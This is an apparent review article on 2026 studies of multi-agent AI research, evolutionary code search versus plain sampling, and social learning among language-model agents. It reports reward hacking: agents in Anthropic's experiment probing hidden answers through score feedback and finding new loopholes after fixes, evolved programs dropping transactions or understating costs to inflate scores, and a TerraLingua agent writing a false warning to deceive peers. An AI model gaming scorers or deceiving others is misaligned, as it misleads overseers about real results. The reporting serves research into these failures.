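H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents all work on different families, H is 3.2 bits. If six of them choose self-training and the other three each choose something else, it is 1.4, and if all nine agree, it is zero. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions and stayed higher in the other. This is diversity collapse without any rule that copies the winner. The agents are the same model and can read the same forum, and either could have pulled them together. Since the experiment changed only the directions, it doesn't separate the two causes.

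In smaller development runs, agents did worse with more detailed guidance. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, they did worse because they could no longer run a small test of an idea first. They also did worse with a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because the list leaned heavily toward self-training.

Agents did better when each had a local copy of all the shared findings than when they searched a database by keyword. The local copy let them come across results they wouldn't have known to look for. Wen and colleagues also prefer agents that read training logs to an evolutionary search that uses only scores. If one bad setting makes training fail, a search based on scores might discard a good idea, while an agent that reads the log can fix the setting and try again. The researchers did not test these lessons at full scale.

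#### Ways around the scorer

The agents found several scorer exploits, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which language model had probably written them, since some models made more mistakes.
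- Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.
- Some changed individual predictions and watched the score to work out the hidden answers.

The third exploit uses the winner's curse as a strategy, because each generation selects for luck on the same test. Limiting submissions stopped the exploits only when agents were allowed about ten across hundreds of hours. With looser limits, agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Agents also found new loopholes after the researchers closed earlier ones.

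Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers chose the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and code for testing methods developed elsewhere. But an ordinary test on unfamiliar data would have missed some methods that relied on patterns in the data. On mathematics and code, these methods also scored well on harder questions, which contained the same patterns.

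### CORAL: a shared folder and no timetable

AlphaEvolve's fixed rules decide which earlier programs the language model sees. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, leave that choice to the agents. Several agents work on the same problem, each with its own copy of the code, and all of them can read and write a shared folder with three parts:

- *Attempts* holds every submitted program and its score.
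- *Notes* holds observations and explanations, including records of what failed.
- *Skills* holds tools and procedures that other agents can reuse.

The agents are *asynchronous*, meaning none waits for the others to finish a round. They have no assigned roles and don't message one another. Each decides what to read, which version to build on and when to submit a program to the scorer. The agents can't see the scorer's code. CORAL interrupts them with reminders to write a note after every submission, organize the shared notes after every ten, and try a fundamentally different approach after five without improvement.

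In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) also let a team of agents organize itself. They argue that systems with a central planner struggle to keep several lines of research going and to remember what has failed.

A single CORAL agent matched or beat OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on eleven mathematical and computing problems when all four used the same language model. It often needed 5 to 20 scored attempts, compared with 60 to 100 for the others. But CORAL agents often test a program themselves before submitting it, and this count leaves out those tests.

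Adding agents helped much more on some tasks than on others. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 for the first two tasks in the table and MiniMax M2.5, a model with freely available weights, for the rest.

| Task | One agent | Four agents | Submissions, one agent | Submissions, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program (processor cycles, lower is better) | 1,350 | 1,103 | 56 | 596 |
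| Packing irregular shapes (higher is better) | 80.2 | 84.2 | 33 | 67 |
| Sending data between clouds (lower is better) | 849.4 | 672.8 | 11 | 12 |
| Packing circles (higher is better) | 2.353 | 2.539 | 29 | 46 |
| Balancing load between processors (higher is better) | 0.128 | 0.129 | 6 | 26 |

The first task is an engineering test published by Anthropic, on which the previous record was 1,363 cycles. Four agents beat the record by 19%, but they made more than ten times as many submissions as a single agent did.

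Qu and colleagues therefore compared four sharing agents with the best of four separate runs, and the sharing agents won on all three problems tested. This is better evidence for sharing than a comparison with one agent. The two groups may still have used unequal resources, because these runs continued until they stopped improving. If each separate run on the engineering test made about 56 submissions, the four together made about 224, compared with 596 for the sharing agents.

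The notes themselves helped. When a single agent could not write notes or skills, its result on the engineering test worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601, and it did worse on the other two problems. In the four-agent run, 36% of attempts built on another agent's program. These attempts improved the score 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and produced two-thirds of new records. However, agents presumably chose the more promising programs to build on, which would raise that success rate even if sharing ideas added nothing.

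A better language model made more difference than a larger team. One agent with Claude Opus 4.6 equalled or beat four agents with MiniMax M2.5 on all eleven problems, although the two setups also used different harnesses. The four agents all start out identical. Qu and colleagues suggest giving them different roles or information in future, which is similar to what worked for Anthropic.

### A society of 936 agents

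In *AgentRxiv* (2025), separate groups of research agents build on one another's papers by uploading finished work to a shared server and searching it for earlier work. A study published in November 2026, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research site alphaXiv, tried something similar on a much larger scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results.

Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about the behavior of small language models. They shared a preprint server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write or fix code or edit the papers. Agents reviewed, cited and audited one another. Unlike in a usual selection loop, no single score decided which studies survived.

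The agents were good at checking numbers. Maier reports 32 public corrections in the first laboratory, and 20 of its 62 agents found errors in their own claims before publishing. When agents recomputed headline results from saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

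One laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. During a pause in reviewing, the journal's editor, an agent, read the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each. One program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own study, found that the test answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

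Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so they could barely tell the two apart. Another agent turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. About half of the criticisms that reviewers had called major overturned a study's main conclusion, as did a fifth of the minor ones. Many agents ran on the same family of models and so missed the same errors.

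The agents had more trouble interpreting results. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Two Gemini models compared 202 agent papers with human preprints from the same months, without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigor and 0.39 lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for repeating experiments. These ratings may be unreliable, because the Gemini models read only the text, and every text-only judge tested elsewhere in the study failed a basic check with scrambled words.

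The gap was much larger in a second comparison, which covered *continual learning*, the problem of teaching a network new things without making it forget old ones.

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favor new methods, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection. Still, in most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and proposed no solution. Chains of citations were also no longer than expected by chance, so there was little sign that the agents were building on one another's discoveries over time.

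### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Those figures do not show that the agents formed a population in the sense used here. Ten thousand agents could evolve a proof by selection, divide it into parts, or work separately until one succeeds. A proof checker would be an unusually reliable scorer for a selection loop, but it only accepts or rejects a proof, so the loop would also need a measure of partial progress, such as the number of intermediate results proved.

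The human contribution is disputed too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Large numbers of agents can also be useful for a search without generations. *No. 027* (Torres, 2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours and identified a previously uncharacterized enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

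### Scorers, sharing and people

| Case | Scorer | What agents share | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Bits per byte after five minutes of training | Nothing in the original; results and ideas in the distributed versions | Write the instructions |
| Anthropic's researchers | Performance gap recovered | Findings and code | Choose the problem, suggest directions, look for exploits |
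| CORAL | A separate program for each problem | Programs, notes and tools | Choose the problem and scorer |
| 936 agents | No common score; reviews and audits | Papers, data, code and messages | Choose topics, pay for computing |
| Navier–Stokes | A computer check of the proof | Unclear | Disputed |

The clearest gains came where a program could score each attempt within minutes or hours. In those cases, people had also already decided what counted as progress. The 936 agents had to decide more of this for themselves, and they mostly produced careful tests of narrow questions. They worked on different subjects and used different models, so the lack of a score may not explain their results.

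A shared score can also narrow a search. In controlled trials within the 936-agent study, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. CORAL's agents could also see every score, yet more than half of the strategy terms each agent used on the engineering test were unique to that agent. CORAL's reminders to change direction may have helped, but Qu and colleagues did not test the team without the reminders.

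## 2026: does evolutionary search beat plain sampling at equal cost?

AlphaEvolve and similar systems make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem, and some of their success may come from the number of attempts alone. To find out what selection adds, researchers have to compare these systems with plain sampling at the same cost. In the route-planner example, the best of 1,000 independent agents saved 16.5%, so a selection loop that made 1,000 attempts would have to beat that to show that selection helped.

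### Two kinds of plain sampling

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, define two controls:

- *Independent sampling* gives a language model the same prompt every time, runs all the programs it writes and keeps the best one. No program influences any other.
- *Sequential conditioned sampling* starts with 20 independent programs. When it asks for each program in the next generation, it adds three earlier ones to the prompt, with their scores, chosen at random from those that ran without errors. After ten generations it starts again from nothing.

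The second control lets the model build on earlier work, but it shows the model poor programs as often as good ones. If an evolutionary system can't beat this control, choosing parents by score adds little.

### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues compared both controls with ShinkaEvolve, the open system designed to waste few samples, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Two of the results in each count were ties. Here are four of the problems (higher is better):

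| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn problem | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres around a central one, in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

(The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.)

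ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could explain the result in any single row. All three $20 methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve on the sphere problem. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the experiment is weak evidence about what evolution can do with far more compute. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets. They cite a later study of mathematical proofs in which each experiment cost hundreds of dollars and a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

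Sampling also did well on programming-contest problems, where both controls beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten with 50 programs per problem. Conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialized system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions, but independent sampling did so in only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first try, so both controls needed an extra debugging step.

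### What mattered more than the search

One of the nine problems asks for a function that minimizes a certain quantity. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three $20 methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the problem's formulation, which none of the search systems could have done. The original version built the function from the first four terms of a series, and the new one used eight, rescaled to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times larger than AlphaEvolve's.

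Hints in the prompt can also make a search look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both sampling methods slightly worse, perhaps because they address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

Noise in the scores also affected which designs the searches picked. Gideoni and colleagues used ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling to design agents that answer questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Each design answered 30 questions three times. The winning designs lost more than 10% in accuracy on the next year's questions, which may have been harder. A hand-written agent that answers each question several times and takes the most common answer lost only about 5%, and it beat all the designs the searches picked. This is the winner's curse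 again, and it affected independent sampling as much as evolution. Retesting the most promising designs more times helped independent sampling pick one that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Paying in tokens

Papers usually measure a search by the number of *proposals*, or candidate programs, it produces. An evolutionary system uses more tokens per proposal than independent sampling because its prompt contains the program to edit and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. An independent sample needs only the task description. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using logs from 600 runs, which covered five problems and three systems: OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adjusts how much it explores as it goes. Each combination of problem and system had 40 runs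 of 200 iterations with GPT-5 mini. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, a difference of about six times on average.

On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve uses about 34,100 tokens per attempt and plain sampling uses about 4,100. At those rates, 1,000 AdaEvolve attempts would use about 34 million tokens, enough for about 8,300 attempts by sampling. AdaEvolve's best score was 32% higher than sampling's when both made the same number of attempts and 23% higher when both used the same number of tokens, so about a quarter of its apparent advantage came from its larger token budget.

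The table shows the range of evolution's lead over independent sampling across the three systems. The last column repeats the equal-token comparison with a different language model.

| Problem | Equal proposals, GPT-5 mini | Equal tokens, GPT-5 mini | Equal tokens, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Sending data between clouds (Cloudcast) | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | 53 to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
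| Packing circles | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Scheduling transactions | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | 15 to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Serving language models (PRISM) | 0% | 0% | 6 to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and problem. The three larger leads were all on Heilbronn. In one of the 12, OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, evolution led by 2% with an equal number of proposals but trailed by 1%, which is within the margin of error, with an equal number of tokens.

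### A fivefold gain from three transactions

The transaction-scheduling figures in the table exclude programs that exploited the scorer. Before Oved and colleagues removed those programs, AdaEvolve's best score on this problem was 5.06 times that of sampling.

The scorer rewarded schedules that finished quickly but never checked whether they included every transaction. *Evolution or Illusion?*, an earlier paper by the same team, reports that AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction from each of the test's three 100-transaction workloads and dropped the other 297. The score is a million divided by one plus the finishing time, so this program, which finished at 46, scored 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, finished at 227 and scored 4,386.

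When only complete schedules counted, AdaEvolve's score fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of plain sampling. Counting tokens had not revealed the problem, because AdaEvolve found the exploit early and with few tokens.

Only 3 of the 120 runs on this problem ended with such a program ranked first, but anyone who keeps the best result from many runs will pick one of those three. The exploit also spread within runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score.

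Cloudcast had a different flaw. Its scorer calculated costs from data the program submitted, so a program could understate its prices and get the same false result every time. Oved and colleagues caught this only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. One such program had raised EvoX's lead from 5% to 8%. The scorers for Heilbronn and circle packing check the output properly, and the audit found no exploits there.

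### Where evolution is worth the cost

Oved and colleagues point out that their comparison favors sampling. They had 8,000 samples per problem, so they stopped the comparison at 28 to 48 million tokens, which used about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. By then, sampling had nearly levelled off on most problems. The last doubling of the sampling budget added nothing on circle packing, 1.4% on Heilbronn and 3.6% on Cloudcast. Evolution was still improving, so a bigger budget would probably increase its lead.

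A small advantage can also matter a lot in mathematics. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record was about 0.07% better than the previous one, so a method whose result was 1% worse would not have set a record.

Evolution seems to help on Heilbronn because a good program can keep improving over many rounds of edits. On the other four problems, a fresh attempt by GPT-5 mini was almost as good as an edit. The size of the lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat plain sampling by an average of 30% on three problems where the two methods had been almost equal with GPT-5 mini.

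In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services, and found a clear advantage for evolution. They scored programs on a scale from 0% for a simple baseline to 100% for a reference controller that knows the true state of the radio channel. On held-out data, independent prompting reached 16.3%, while evolution reached 32.1% from scratch and 51.0% when it began with an existing program. Both methods made the same number of proposals, which favors evolution because its prompts are longer and cost more. However, each evolution prompt contained only one parent program and a summary of its results, so the difference in cost was probably smaller than in systems that show the model part of an archive.

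### Keeping only the best program

Where selection helps, it may work without islands and archives. *Hill sampling* keeps only the best program so far. In each round, a language model writes many separate edits to that program (for example, 512), and the best edited version replaces it if it scores at least as well. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) compared this method with making every edit to the original program, using the same number of model calls for both.

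Hill sampling did better on circle packing and on Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping functions. On circle packing, it beat the best published result by less than a hundred-millionth after 14 rounds, which took under five hours on eight GPUs. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, there was no clear difference. The starting program for this problem searched among integers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers that may be in the millions, so editing it was a poor way to begin.

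Beck and colleagues then tried adding other features on the Erdős problem, including several parents, deliberately varied parents, separate subpopulations and feedback from running the code. None gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. Language models may depend less on an archive for variety because they can make large changes in one edit. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a similarly simple loop, a single script with no archive or subpopulations, that broke ten circle-packing records for $28.

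A much larger study, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It started from almost the same method as hill sampling and added the parts of OpenEvolve one at a time, testing 30 search methods on 12 combinations of model and problem with over 3.1 million model outputs. The most promising version used the best program as the parent 80% of the time and otherwise picked any earlier program at random. Its advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. The full OpenEvolve design came last, with an estimated 3% chance of beating the simple method on at least seven of the 12 combinations. All the models were fairly small, with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

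Gupta and colleagues got better results by starting 12 runs with different methods and cutting the number to five, then two, then one as the runs progressed. This cost as much as five full runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the simple method, though they calculated this by resampling finished runs. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12.3% improvement in average score over the strongest island method, achieved only by shifting model calls between parallel runs.

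How the budget is divided between runs can also change which evolutionary system looks best. *Evolution or Illusion?* compares many short runs with a few long ones. With a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best on PRISM with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last with one run per system and first with forty. The later audit weakens that example, since EvoX's top program on Cloudcast had misreported its prices. But the lead also changed on Heilbronn, where the audit found no exploits. AdaEvolve was ahead there with one run per system, and EvoX was narrowly ahead with forty.

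### Tests with stronger models

Two studies from late 2026 used stronger models to compare evolutionary systems with coding agents that plan their own search, but neither included independent sampling.

Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, gave an agent a database of all earlier attempts and let it decide what to read and what to try next. It could apply the selection rule of MAP-Elites with a single query, or ignore it. With Claude Opus 5, the agent got down to 1,016 processor cycles on Anthropic's engineering test for $25, and to 960 for $100. OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX ended between 1,098 and 1,174 cycles after spending up to $118 each. Most of the paper's results come from single runs, but in repeated runs on nine tasks, the agent had the best average on every task. On a scheduling task with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, four agents sharing a database found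 good solutions sooner than one agent, but not at a clearly lower cost.

*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. When both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a coding agent beat OpenEvolve at improving a program for the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), but OpenEvolve did better at scheduling factory jobs. They may not have used equal compute. The route-finding program was already an advanced evolutionary algorithm written by experts. None of the agents, including one with GPT-6 Astra, improved it more than Lv and colleagues did by reducing one setting, its population size, from 300 to 100.

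## 2026: do agents gain from seeing one another's work?

An evolutionary search copies programs by a fixed rule. In systems such as CORAL and Group-Evolving Agents, agents also read one another's results and decide what to use. Researchers who study human and animal culture have long asked when such copying is useful, and they have found that it can benefit each individual who copies without benefiting the group as a whole.

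### Rogers's paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers described this puzzle in 1988. Suppose many agents each need a route planner for a city whose roads keep changing. A planner that suits the current roads earns 10 points per round. An agent can search for one, which always works but costs 4 points, or copy for free whatever another agent used in the previous round. Each round, there is a 20% chance that the roads have changed and all the old planners are worthless. (The numbers are invented.)

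| Share of agents that copy | Average earned by a copier | Earned by a searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8.0 | 6 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 6 |
| 62.5% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 6 |

The first copier does well because all the other agents have searched. As copying spreads, agents increasingly copy from other copiers, whose planners may be several rounds out of date. If agents switch to whichever strategy scores more, the population settles at 62.5% copiers. Each agent then scores 6 points on average, the same as if nobody could copy.

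One way to protect variety is to limit who sees whose work, as island models do. In simulations that David Lazer and Allan Friedman published in 2007, well-connected groups improved faster at first, but sparsely connected ones found better solutions in the long run because no single solution could spread so quickly. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found in 2016 that groups of people produced more complex innovations when each member could see only some of the others. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of agents, cites a similar result for groups of language models.

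### Counting every token

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, tested whether language models can escape the paradox. Each agent in their experiments has its own tasks and earns rewards only for those, and nobody tells it to cooperate. The main measure is

ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C)

where J(C) is the average reward the agents are earning by the time the whole population has used C tokens. Both populations have the same number of agents, but only those in the social one can see their peers. The agent that makes a discovery pays for the search, and agents that copy it pay only to acquire and use it.

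Reward per token would be an easier test to pass, because a population can raise it just by stopping its search when progress slows. Jha and colleagues use the term *recursive social improvement* only if ΔJ is positive and agents also revise what they copy and pass it on.

### Ten agents and 25 options

The first experiment adapts a 2010 tournament in which the strongest learning strategies relied heavily on copying. Ten agents choose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option has a fixed average payoff, but individual payoffs vary. Before choosing, a social agent may look at one peer's last choice and its payoff. Each agent can use up to 4,096 tokens per round, including any used to look at a peer, and earns nothing if it runs out before choosing.

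To check that peers had something to offer, Jha and colleagues first ran a simple algorithm without a language model. It favors options that have paid well, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. A social version uses the same rule to decide whether to look at a peer, and which one. It earned about 0.26 points more per round than the solo version, mainly by finding good options sooner. (The best of the 25 options would be expected to pay about 3.8.)

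Three language models did not manage this. The table shows how social populations differed from solo ones, with standard errors where a ± appears.

| Model | Reward per round at equal cost | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −52% |

None of the differences at equal cost was statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons. The drop in reward per token was significant only for GPT-OSS.

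When GPT-OSS agents used an option they had learned from a peer, 93% of the time it was better than any they had found themselves. But once they could see good options, they stopped looking for new ones, and the social population tried far fewer options than the solo one. In Anthropic's experiment with nine researcher agents, either the shared model or the shared forum could have made the agents converge. Here the solo and social agents ran the same model, so seeing peers' work was enough to narrow the search.

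Qwen's social agents also spent so many tokens reasoning about whom to watch that they made a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for solo agents.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem, and gave solo populations the same treatment for comparison:

- *Reserving tokens.* Agents had to keep half their tokens for the choice itself. Qwen's social agents then completed about 20 percentage points more of their rounds. Qwen and Ministral showed small gains from seeing peers, but GPT-OSS still did worse than alone.
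- *Forcing independent search.* In a random 15% of cases, an agent could not look at a peer and had to try an option it had neither chosen nor seen. GPT-OSS populations explored more, but this did not give social agents a reliable advantage either. Ministral's solo agents gained 1.03 points per round and its social agents only 0.33, while the social agents also failed to finish more of their rounds.

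The fixes worked for the problems they targeted, so the models must also have had trouble weighing one another's work against their own findings.

### Agents that copy and revise skills

In the second experiment, agents could improve what they copied. Each agent had a *skill file*, written instructions for answering questions that come with several precise requirements. An agent could revise its file with OpenEvolve, test it again or leave it alone. Social agents could also copy a peer's latest file and see its training score. Each condition had six populations of five agents, which ran for an initial round and 49 more. An answer to one of the 200 held-out questions counted as correct only if it met every requirement.

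| Social minus solo, in percentage points | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at equal cost | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Average accuracy during learning | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Final accuracy | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |

GLM's social populations improved sooner, but the solo ones had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's social populations were no more accurate than its solo ones, but used a third fewer tokens for learning. Some of that reduction comes from the experiment's design, because a copied file already has a score, while a new revision has to go through 100 training examples.

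Neither difference at equal cost was statistically significant. The GPT-OSS result makes a gain of more than about one point unlikely. The GLM result is consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 3 points, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a useful effect.

Agents built on one another's work. By the end, 83% of GPT-OSS's skill files and 57% of GLM's had at some point been revised by one agent, then copied and revised again by another. But all five files in a GPT-OSS social population typically descended from one first revision, and those in a GLM population from about two. Solo agents can't copy one another's files, so their populations kept about five lineages. The low counts in social populations show that agents relied on a few early ideas, though files in the same lineage can still differ.

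The models were small or inexpensive, and no population had more than ten agents. All agents in a population ran the same model and, in the second experiment, trained on the same 100 examples. A peer's file could therefore save an agent some searching, but it could not contain lessons from examples the agent had never seen. Sharing might help agents more if their experience differed.

### Building something together

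SwarmWorld, which Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler released in August 2026, gave agents more to share. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), hundreds of initially identical agents live in a simulated world, where they combine materials into devices and program them. The researchers then remove the agents and test whether the devices keep working under disturbances the agents had never seen.

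Societies of agents that shared a world developed a broader and more resilient collection of devices than a strong baseline that took the best of many isolated searches. Isolated search remained competitive for the single strongest device, though. In *SwarmWorld*, Downes (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that interaction matters most when agents have to build and maintain a whole set of technologies, rather than produce one record-setting object.

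This fits the arithmetic of selection, in which any loss of variety hurts a search for a single best result. A society that depends on many devices also needs agents to repair them and adapt old designs, and an agent working alone has to do all of that itself. In SwarmWorld, some agents became explorers and others became builders or caretakers, without anyone assigning these roles. The society also formed loosely linked neighborhoods with a few connectors between them, much like the partly connected groups that did well in earlier studies.

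TerraLingua started twenty agents on a grid where food was scarce. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps and could have offspring, share or steal energy, and leave written notes that outlasted it. One condition tested what happened when agents could write notes but not see any.

| Average over five runs | Notes visible | Notes invisible |
|---|---|---|
| How long the population survived, in steps | 1,671 | 2,251 |
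| Notes written per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |

Populations that could not read the notes lasted longer. *TerraLingua* suggests that this was because their agents had less to process. Qwen's agents had a similar problem when they spent too long on their peers. But the populations that could not read the notes were also less altruistic, more aggressive and less cooperative. Not all the notes were helpful; one agent wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south so that it could have the area to itself. The experiment did not score how useful the notes were, so the evidence that sharing changed behavior is clearer than the evidence that it led to any improvement.

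### Dividing one task among agents

Agents can also share work by splitting up a single task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The team members worked independently, talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or both talked and reported. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and the same total compute, so each team member had less compute than the agent working alone.

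The results ranged from an 80.8% improvement over a single agent to a 70% decline. The largest gain came from teams with a coordinator doing financial analysis, because the agents could work on separate parts. In web browsing, agents that talked to one another did 9.2% better than one alone. Every type of team did worse than a single agent at planning in a game, by 39 to 70%. Each step of a plan depends on the ones before, so when a team splits up the planning, no agent knows the whole plan.

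Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent already solved more than 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still used tokens. This threshold is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. However, the model correctly predicted the best team design for 87% of the cases held back to test it.

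Kim and colleagues estimate that teams whose members worked independently amplified errors the most, by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. The coordinator could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. In a selection loop, the scorer catches some mistakes by rejecting programs that fail.

Discussion alone may not be enough to combine what agents know. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes a test by Anthropic in which the evidence that all four agents have points to the wrong answer, and only one or a few of them have the facts that reveal the right one. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 reached about 85%, so the ability to learn from peers varies greatly between models.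 Results from small models may therefore not apply to the strongest ones.

### Could a million agents do what one can't?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that large groups of agents will mostly help by solving many problems sooner. He says that their ability to solve harder problems grows very slowly with their number and may stop growing. He compares measured gains with those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The measured gains are far smaller than the assumed ones at 100 agents, and the gap becomes enormous when he extrapolates both to a billion.

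More activity also doesn't bring a proportional increase in useful work. Naam points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. He tentatively estimates that the current feedback from AI into AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

His distinction between solving problems faster and solving harder ones is less clear when a computer can check the answer. If each agent has a small chance of finding a proof, adding agents makes a harder problem solvable. Adding agents would not help if the problem required an idea the model could never produce. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't settle this, because nobody has reported how a much smaller group would have done with the same compute.

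A more general reply is that the limits on working in parallel can change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* accepts that these limits could delay rapid progress, but argues that technology may let people use more research effort at once. It still considers an explosion in technological progress probable. The difference between Mythos 5 and other models in Anthropic's test is a small example of this kind of improvement. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, goes further and defines the frontier of AI by what colonies of models can accomplish together.

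Naam accepts that better ways of dividing up problems would change his conclusion, and says he would like more experimental data. His case is strong as a description of the gains measured so far, but much weaker as a forecast for a billion agents, because it extrapolates from a group of 100 to one ten million times larger. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, doubts that the question matters much while the underlying models are improving so quickly.

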